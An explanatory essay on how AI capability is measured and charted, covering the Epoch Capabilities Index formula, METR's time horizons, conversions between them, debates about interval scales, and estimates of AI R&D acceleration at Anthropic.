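Running an old model on a new test doesn't help compare it with other models if the test is far too hard for it. OpenAI's GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on the FrontierMath problems. A test can also be too easy. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses these cases to explain why one benchmark can't track progress for long. Most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, meaning that the best systems all score near the top.

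A chart that covers many years needs a scale that outlasts any single benchmark. Epoch AI estimates one from scores on dozens of overlapping benchmarks. METR instead describes each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is:

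score = sigmoid(a(C − D)) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. A benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them needs only slightly more capability to do most of them.

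In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with D = 2 and a = 3, a(C − D) is 3 × (1.60 − 2) = −1.2 for GPT-4, which gives a score of 23%. For GPT-5 it is 3 × (2.65 − 2) = 1.95, which gives 88%. With the same slope, an easier or harder benchmark would hardly separate them:

| Invented benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (high) |
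|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 0) | 99.2% | 99.96% |
| Medium (D = 2) | 23% | 88% |
| Hard (D = 4) | 0.07% | 1.7% |

Capability differs by 1.05 in every row, but this produces a gap of about 65 points on the medium benchmark and less than 2 points on the others.

### How overlapping models link the benchmarks

Nobody knows C, D and a in advance, so a program has to estimate them all from the scores. It can put two models on the same scale even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

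Suppose an old model was tested only on an old benchmark, a new model only on a new benchmark, and a third model, released between them, on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, both benchmarks have a slope of 2.

1. The old model scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
2. The middle model scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above that difficulty.
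3. The middle model scores 12% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 1 unit higher still.
4. The new model scores 50% on the new benchmark, so its capability equals the new benchmark's difficulty.

The new model is therefore 2 units above the old one. But the whole comparison depends on the middle model's results. If that model had scored 16% on the new benchmark instead of 12%, perhaps because of a better harness, the estimated gap would shrink to about 1.8 units. With many connecting models, such errors partly cancel out.

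Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then computed the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The calculation used no release dates or compute figures, so the method doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better.

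The quality of the result still depends on the input scores. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, but it collected others from outside sources that used different harnesses. Faulty tasks can also cap a benchmark's scores well below 100%, which the basic formula doesn't allow for.

Difficulty is especially hard to estimate for the hardest benchmarks. If every model scores close to zero, we can't tell from the scores whether the benchmark is somewhat too hard for them or vastly too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

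### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. The data therefore can't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

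GPT-5's capability of 2.65 therefore doesn't mean that it is 66% more capable than GPT-4, which has 1.60. If WinoGrande's difficulty had been set at 10, the numbers would have been 12.65 and 11.60, a difference of 9%. The relative sizes of gaps, however, are the same whatever zero and unit we choose. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.16, slightly more than halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

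### What has changed in the current index

The current ECI uses the same formula, but Epoch AI's methodology page describes a different way of fitting it.

| | 2025 paper | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Zero and unit | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 |
| Models included | At least four benchmark scores | At least four scores between 10% and 90%, after normalization |
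| Size of typical errors | Treated as the same for all scores | Smaller near 0% and 100%, and different for each benchmark |
| Result | One best estimate | A range of plausible values and their mean |

The new treatment of errors makes sense because scores have less room to vary near the top or bottom of the scale. If scores on a benchmark are typically 10 points off when the expected score is 50%, the index assumes they are typically about 4 points off when the expected score is 95%.

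Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values it fixes by definition. The intervals describe the other models' positions relative to those two.

The inclusion rule excludes models whose scores are nearly all at the extremes, because such scores contain little information. It could also delay an ECI for a very strong model that scores above 90% on almost every benchmark, until it has been tested on enough hard ones. Epoch AI periodically refits the index with new data, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested the model. All the values in a chart should therefore come from the same edition of the index.

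Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle benchmark from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see more than twice the improvement that someone following WeirdML would.

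### Building a time horizon

METR's time horizon doesn't need overlapping benchmarks, because METR gets the difficulty of each task from people. Its contractors are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally receive the same instructions and tools as the AI system and try to finish as quickly as possible.

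METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2 hours 20 minutes. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

METR then prepares the AI system by choosing a harness and fixing spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. It runs the system six times on each task in the main set, and people review the runs flagged for possible cheating before METR finalizes the scores.

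The last step is to fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. In a simple form, for a task that takes a person time t:

success rate = sigmoid(b(log₂ H − log₂ t))

H is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the expression in brackets is zero and the success rate is 50%. This is the same curve as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.

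Take an invented system with a two-hour horizon and b = 0.6:

| Human time for the task | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours can have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. If its success rate fell more steeply with task length (b = 1.2), the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 54 minutes. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they do short tasks.

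A horizon has a more familiar unit than the ECI, but is easy to apply too widely. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its long tasks are meant to be single pieces of work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals another fault. METR also found different horizons in different fields, and expects them to vary by several powers of ten across all economically valuable tasks, so readers learn very little from the label "a two-hour AI" unless they know which tasks it refers to.

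### Converting one scale to the other

If the ECI and the time horizon both measure something like general capability, they should rise together. Ho and colleagues tested this with METR's data. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models and used the rest to check it:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The capability score accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). We can compare the formula's results with the horizons METR published for its original and January 2026 suites, before it corrected its curve-fitting in March.

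| Model | Formula | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

For both models, the formula's value lies between METR's two estimates. This is a check that the scales are consistent, but it doesn't count as a successful forecast because these models may have been used to fit the formula.

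The combined score also predicted time horizons better than most individual benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model, although it tests coding and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but this was based on only about ten models.

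An R² of 0.85 doesn't prove that the two measures capture the same ability, because almost any two measures that rise with each generation of models will be closely correlated. The conversion is also sensitive to small errors. Since a capability increase of 0.19 doubles the time horizon, an error of 0.1 in capability changes the estimated time horizon by about 45%. A conversion fitted to models from 2025 may also be wrong for those from late 2026.

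### METR's update of November 2026

METR's January suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones. The update also includes an index called MCI, and an appendix explains its modelling method.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% time horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, these models fail about half the tasks of that length.

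The figure also depends heavily on judgments about how long people would take, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Most of the times for the longest tasks were already estimates in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks were all double the true times, the true horizon would be about 20 hours instead of 40. At the reported pace, that difference equals 3.6 months of progress.

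The models did less well on tasks that need judgment. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models appear to have improved on the first task. A year earlier, METR had rated every model's evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", according to Faisal, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than what its researchers would need for their own work. The ratings show that models have improved but not by how much, because nobody has established how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are.

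METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it can't predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, who led the earlier comparison of agents' accuracy and cost, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the weak results.

One likely reason for the gap is that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning where no program can check the answer. For example, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. METR's time-horizon tasks and many of the benchmarks in the ECI have checkable answers, so both scales concentrate on work that developers can most easily train models to do. In earlier follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole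 instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

### What one number hides

Under the ECI formula, a model with a higher capability score (C) should do better on every benchmark, but real models do better on some benchmarks than their scores predict and worse on others. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on coding, and Google DeepMind more on images and other kinds of input.

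Greg Burnham published an analysis of essentially the same scores at Epoch AI in 2025. He used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

The first combination roughly matched the ECI. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because Claude models are often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Together the two explained most of the variation in scores. Two models with equal ECI scores can therefore suit different jobs.

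The mix of benchmarks affects the ranking more when models' scores are close. The ten best models in the 2025 paper were within about 0.2 units of one another, so a different mix could easily change their order. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 units apart, and no reasonable mix would put GPT-4 ahead.

A single capability number for each system still predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. This slightly overstates the number's predictive power, because the program had used the same scores to estimate the capabilities.

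The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks, because the method uses one average score per benchmark, not the results for each question. If someone splits a mathematics benchmark into two halves and enters them separately, mathematics gets twice the weight, even though the models have answered the same questions. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmark developers don't publish them.

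### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same increase, as it does for temperature in degrees Celsius. We need such a scale to call one new model a big leap and another a small improvement. Lewis thinks AI scores don't provide one because they measure something related to capability instead of capability itself.

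The same gain in a benchmark score can matter more at some points on the scale than at others. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 1% would transform the world, while going from 50% to 51% would matter much less. On another test, the last few points might matter most, because users can't rely on a system until it almost never fails.

Lewis accepts that higher scores usually mean better systems. But if scores only rank systems, we can't use them to work out how fast AI is improving, whether progress is accelerating, or how much capability a developer gains from more compute.

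This objection also applies to the ECI. Its formula stretches out the crowded scores near 0% and 100%, but the equal steps come from the formula and not from the data. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We could replace each capability C with a new number, C* = e^C, and change the formula to sigmoid(a(ln C* − D)). Every predicted score would stay the same, so benchmark results could not distinguish the two versions. But the three capabilities would now be 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The two equal steps of 1 would become steps of 4.7 and 12.7, so steady progress would look like acceleration.

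One answer to Lewis is that a step of a given size on the ECI always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark (the success rate divided by the failure rate) by the same factor, wherever on the scale the step begins. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the odds by e^(3 × 1.05), or about 23, and another step of the same size would multiply them by about 23 again. That makes the unit less arbitrary than it first appears, but Lewis could reply that equal changes in the odds of passing a test needn't be equally important.

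Many uses don't need an abstract measure of capability. An employer may only want to know how many hours of human work a system can replace, and hours are real units. The time horizon comes closer to measuring this than the ECI does, but there are still several ways to compare two increases in it. Going from one minute to one hour multiplies the time horizon by 60, as does going from one hour to 60 hours. However, the first increase saves a worker 59 more minutes on each completed task, while the second saves 59 more hours. Either comparison may be useful, but we can't determine from the data which better represents an equal gain in capability.

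Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what a capability of 3 would mean. They suggest comparing gaps on the scale with familiar ones, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This helps readers interpret the scale, but it assumes that equal gaps represent equal gains. Lewis's objection therefore applies to strong claims about the size of an improvement, but not to using these scales to rank models.

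### Why distances in months and compute survive

We can avoid most of Lewis's problem by measuring the gap between two systems in time instead of points. We ask how long ago the frontier, the best score at each date, first reached the weaker system's level.

Suppose the frontier score was 20 in January 2024, 50 in January 2025 and 80 in January 2026. A smaller company releases a model in January 2026 that scores 50. We can stretch the scale by squaring every score, which keeps the models in the same order.

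| | Original score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, January 2024 | 20 | 400 |
| Frontier, January 2025 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Frontier, January 2026 | 80 | 6,400 |
| Smaller company's model, January 2026 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Frontier gain during 2024 | 30 | 2,100 |
| Frontier gain during 2025 | 30 | 3,900 |
| Smaller company's lag | 12 months | 12 months |

Squaring the scores made equal gains in score very unequal. The lag is 12 months on both scales, because the smaller company's model matches the January 2025 frontier however we rescale the scores.

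Any stretching of the scores that preserves their order leaves the lag unchanged. If F(t) is the frontier score at date t and s is the model's score, we find the lag by solving F(t) = s for t. If we apply an increasing function g to all the scores, the equation becomes g(F(t)) = g(s). Since g never gives two different scores the same value, the solution is the same date.

The argument also applies to compute. If an old training method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10²⁴, the new method needs a tenth of the compute. Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms doesn't change that. Converting a whole chart from Ho and colleagues' capability scores to time horizons wouldn't change any lag in months either, because their formula always gives a longer horizon for a higher capability. If lags measured directly on the two scales differ, the scales must rank some models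 differently or their measurements must be noisy.

Horizontal distances do depend slightly on the scale when a score falls between two observations. If the smaller company's model scored 65, a straight line between the frontier scores of 50 and 80 would put it 6 months behind on the original scale and about 6.7 months behind on the squared scale. Without assuming a straight line, we know only that the frontier passed 65 at some point during 2025. More frequent observations would narrow that range.

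Noise can cause larger errors, especially where progress on a test has been slow. If the frontier gained only 2 points in a year, an error of 1 point in a model's score could shift its estimated lag by six months. The problem is even worse on a saturated benchmark, because the frontier score may be nearly the same on many dates.

A model that sets a record score can't be matched to an earlier date, because no earlier model reached that score. We can measure its lead in time only after competitors catch up, so any claim on release day that it is "six months ahead" depends on a forecast.

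Measuring in months also doesn't solve the problem of specialization. A model may be three months behind in coding and a year behind in understanding images, and a lag based on a combined score would describe neither. Measuring in months doesn't fix comparisons between scores from different harnesses or budgets either, because a change in harness or budget can change the order of the models.

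## Capability plotted against release date

A chart by release date needs only a score and a date for each model, so it can include models whose size, data and training methods are secret. Its main use is to estimate a rate of improvement. That estimate depends on which models the analyst fits a line to, when the line begins and what counts as a model's release date.

### Record-setters and the rest

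A line fitted to every model shows how the average release changes over time. That average can fall even in a year when the best systems improve a lot, because companies also release small, cheap models. Epoch AI and METR have therefore usually fitted the line only to models that scored higher than everything released before them.

This selection favors lucky scores. Suppose measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If two equally capable models are tested, the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. With ten, it will be about 3.1 points too high. A constant excess wouldn't affect the slope, but if the number of models near the frontier grows from two to ten, the record rises by about 2 points without any model becoming more capable.

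Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats its analysis with three other ways of preparing the data. The first keeps only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second takes the best score available on each day, which can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Suppose a company's models improve steadily by 12 points a year. Its best public model is on average 6 points behind its latest work if it releases yearly, but only half a point behind if it releases monthly. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore raises its charted score by an average of 5.5 points, even though its research hasn't sped up. The third method avoids this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

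### From a slope to a doubling time

A trend in the ECI is a straight line on a linear scale. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 20-point gain, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, takes about 17 months.

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts fit the line to their logarithms:

log₂ H = a + bt

H is the time horizon, t is the date in years and b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 12/b months. If the frontier time horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, b is 3 and the doubling time is 4 months. On a linear scale, the same steady trend looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply.

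The ECI has no doubling time of its own because its zero is arbitrary, but capability can be converted into time horizons, which do have one. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the scale of their 2025 paper, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Under their conversion formula, the time horizon would grow by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. It would double about every 4 months, with a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months across the interval.

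### How the start date changes the answer

METR's January 2026 data give a different doubling time for each starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

These rates lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in that data. After two more years at the slowest rate, the frontier would reach about 70 hours, which is less than two weeks of full-time work. At the fastest rate, it would reach about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work.

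A later start date gives a better estimate of the current pace if the pace has changed, but it leaves fewer models to fit. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's original report had already suggested a doubling every three to five months from 2024, based on only six data points. The January results supported the faster trend. An analyst who chooses the start date after looking at the chart can pick the steepest stretch, so publishing several fits, as METR did, is safer.

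METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but this hardly affects these rates. Lowering the last point of a two-year line by 20% would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days. The doubling time reported in November 2026, alongside METR's new suite of longer tasks, is about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth a year. That is slower than the 89-day fit, but the models and tasks are different, so it isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

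### Testing for a change of pace

One way to test for acceleration is to compare a straight line with a line that has one break. A program tries many dates for the break and picks the one that gives the best fit. Ho and colleagues used this method and found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. By their conversion formula, the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 6.4 to 3.3 months.

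Both of these slopes fall outside the interval of 0.45 to 0.67 for the single straight line. That interval shows how uncertain the slope is if the trend is straight, so it can't reveal a change in pace.

A line with a break always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because its two slopes can be equal. But noise alone can produce an apparent break. In the paper's simulations, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but the rate of false alarms averaged 38%. Suppose that 38% of periods of steady progress set off an alarm, and that the pace doubles in 10 periods out of 100. There would be about 34 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. An early alarm is a reason to collect more data, but it isn't enough to conclude that progress has sped up.

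In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stricter test to compare eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how well the curve predicted later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It mainly compared the curves by their error over the next six months. A curve that had merely fitted noise would tend to predict badly.

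Epoch AI ran this test on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. All but the WeirdML index showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit those three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

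On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The test is therefore evidence of a faster pace in those fields, but much weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade.

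### Which date to use

A model can be dated by when its training finished, when the developer's staff began using it, when the company announced it or when the public could use it. The right date to plot depends on the question. The public release date suits a customer comparing products. The end of training is closer to when the developer achieved the capability, and the start of internal use is when the model could begin to help with the developer's own research. The announcement date is the least informative of the four, since a company can announce a model months before anyone outside can use it.

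If the delay between training and release is constant, plotting models by release date instead of the date training finished moves the line sideways without changing its slope, but a changing delay does affect the slope. Suppose a developer finishes training two models 12 months apart, and the second scores 14 points higher. If it releases the first after one month and the second after four, the release dates are 15 months apart, and the apparent rate is 11.2 points a year instead of 14.

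Unreleased models have no release date, so the analyst must choose another date to plot. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic used the day each of these models became available to most employees. This works well if the older models on the chart are dated the same way. Plotting older models by release date and newer ones by internal availability would exaggerate recent progress. For example, if an older model was in internal use for three months before its release, and a newer model became available internally 12 months after that release, the chart would show 15 months of progress as 12, making the slope 25% too steep.

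### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Its benchmark evidence is the trend over time in the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

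Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three internal models that Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026.

These models also help to distinguish a faster pace from a one-off jump. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year:

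| Time since the change | One-off jump of 9 points, then the old pace | 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19 points | 19 points |
| 2 years | 29 points | 38 points |

The total gains are equal after one year, so the evidence has to come from how the scores moved during that year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule this out. Brinsa describes METR's view more cautiously, writing only that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible. That caution seems right, because the period after the break is only about a year long.

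The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some important uncertainties. According to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to treating capability scores as an interval scale also applies, because stretching part of the scale would change the ratio of the two slopes.

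The estimate also depends on which companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An understated earlier pace would inflate the ratio. For example, if the true earlier pace was 25% higher than measured, 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

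The Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, adds that the speed-up may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR's overall judgment of "around twice" is therefore based on more than the AECI, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

This wide uncertainty makes it hard to say whether a company has crossed a threshold. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version of that document to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR said the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly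 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Training compute and the redactions

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic had shown it training-compute figures for many areas of its work. METR needed to know whether this compute had begun to grow faster, because scores should continue along the old line if compute keeps growing at its old rate and each increase helps as much as before. A steeper line would require faster growth in compute or some other cause.

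Outsiders can't repeat this check, because Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR used. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

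thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Readers have good reason to take METR's judgment seriously, but they shouldn't treat the missing pages as if they settled the matter.

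### Other explanations for the break

METR attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to the use of AI in research, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the break occurred. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes that one such cause may be that Anthropic got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

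On the ordinary ECI, the industry's frontier sped up in 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change in pace then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, at different times, and the industry as a whole did not speed up fourfold. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so there is less reason to assume they explain Anthropic's.

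METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this account. The internal models are also consistent with it, because nostalgebraist expects a steeper line after the break and METR found one. A further increase in Anthropic's pace during 2027 would be harder to explain as a late start on reasoning. Both accounts could be partly right, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI assistance sustaining it.

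Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether a larger model, Mythos, had brought future gains forward. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. A company can't repeat such a jump in size every few months, so progress would slow again afterwards. Todd thought this was one of the likelier explanations at the time, but METR's later finding on training compute counts against it as an explanation for the whole year.

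Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made the researchers more productive, but argues that it deserves less of the credit. Researchers also need compute to run their experiments, and a company has a strong incentive to buy more of it when AI lets them test more ideas. He uses a model in which:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

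If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and R&D compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If R&D compute also doubles, the rate of progress doubles, so labour alone accounts for less than half of the increase in this example. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for under 50% of Anthropic's acceleration, while METR guesses about 80%.

His estimate is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can expand its experiments faster without changing the growth of its main training runs. Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI could use it, neither increase would have happened without AI. But Tadepalli's separation of the two is more useful for someone deciding whether to restrict R&D compute.

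### Measuring a lag in months

Analysts also use charts by date to measure how many months open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the overall frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on the ECI.

That figure is more than a year old, and the lag can change with the frontier's rate of progress even when the gap in scores stays the same. If open-weight models stay 7 points behind, they are a year behind when the frontier gains 7 points a year and six months behind when it gains 14.

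The average also depends on how the analyst treats records that nobody has matched yet. Suppose open-weight models matched one record after three months and another after four, but still haven't matched a third after six. The two matched records average 3.5 months. Counting the third as at least six months raises the average to at least 4.3. Leaving out unmatched records therefore makes the followers look closer than they are, especially just after a large advance at the frontier.

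Internal models complicate the comparison further. If the leading company's staff have been using a stronger model for three months before its release, an open-weight model three months behind the public frontier is about six months behind the best model in use. The three-month lag is relevant to a customer choosing between products, but a government that wants to know how soon a newly developed capability will be freely available needs the six-month lag.

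### What moves along with the date

The same slope can have different causes. Of the frontier's 14 ECI points a year, 10 might come from higher spending on compute and 4 from better methods, or the other way round. The chart would look the same in both cases as long as spending kept growing. If spending stopped growing, the pace would fall to 4 points a year in the first case and 10 in the second.

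OpenAI's records show how much the causes of capability gains can change. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

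Pre-training then began to improve faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one break to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Even this may not mean that OpenAI's research sped up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that contained the research accumulated over that time. If so, the line is steep because a backlog of research arrived at once, and it should flatten when the backlog runs out. There is also some doubt about the measurement. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the set of text it used was small.

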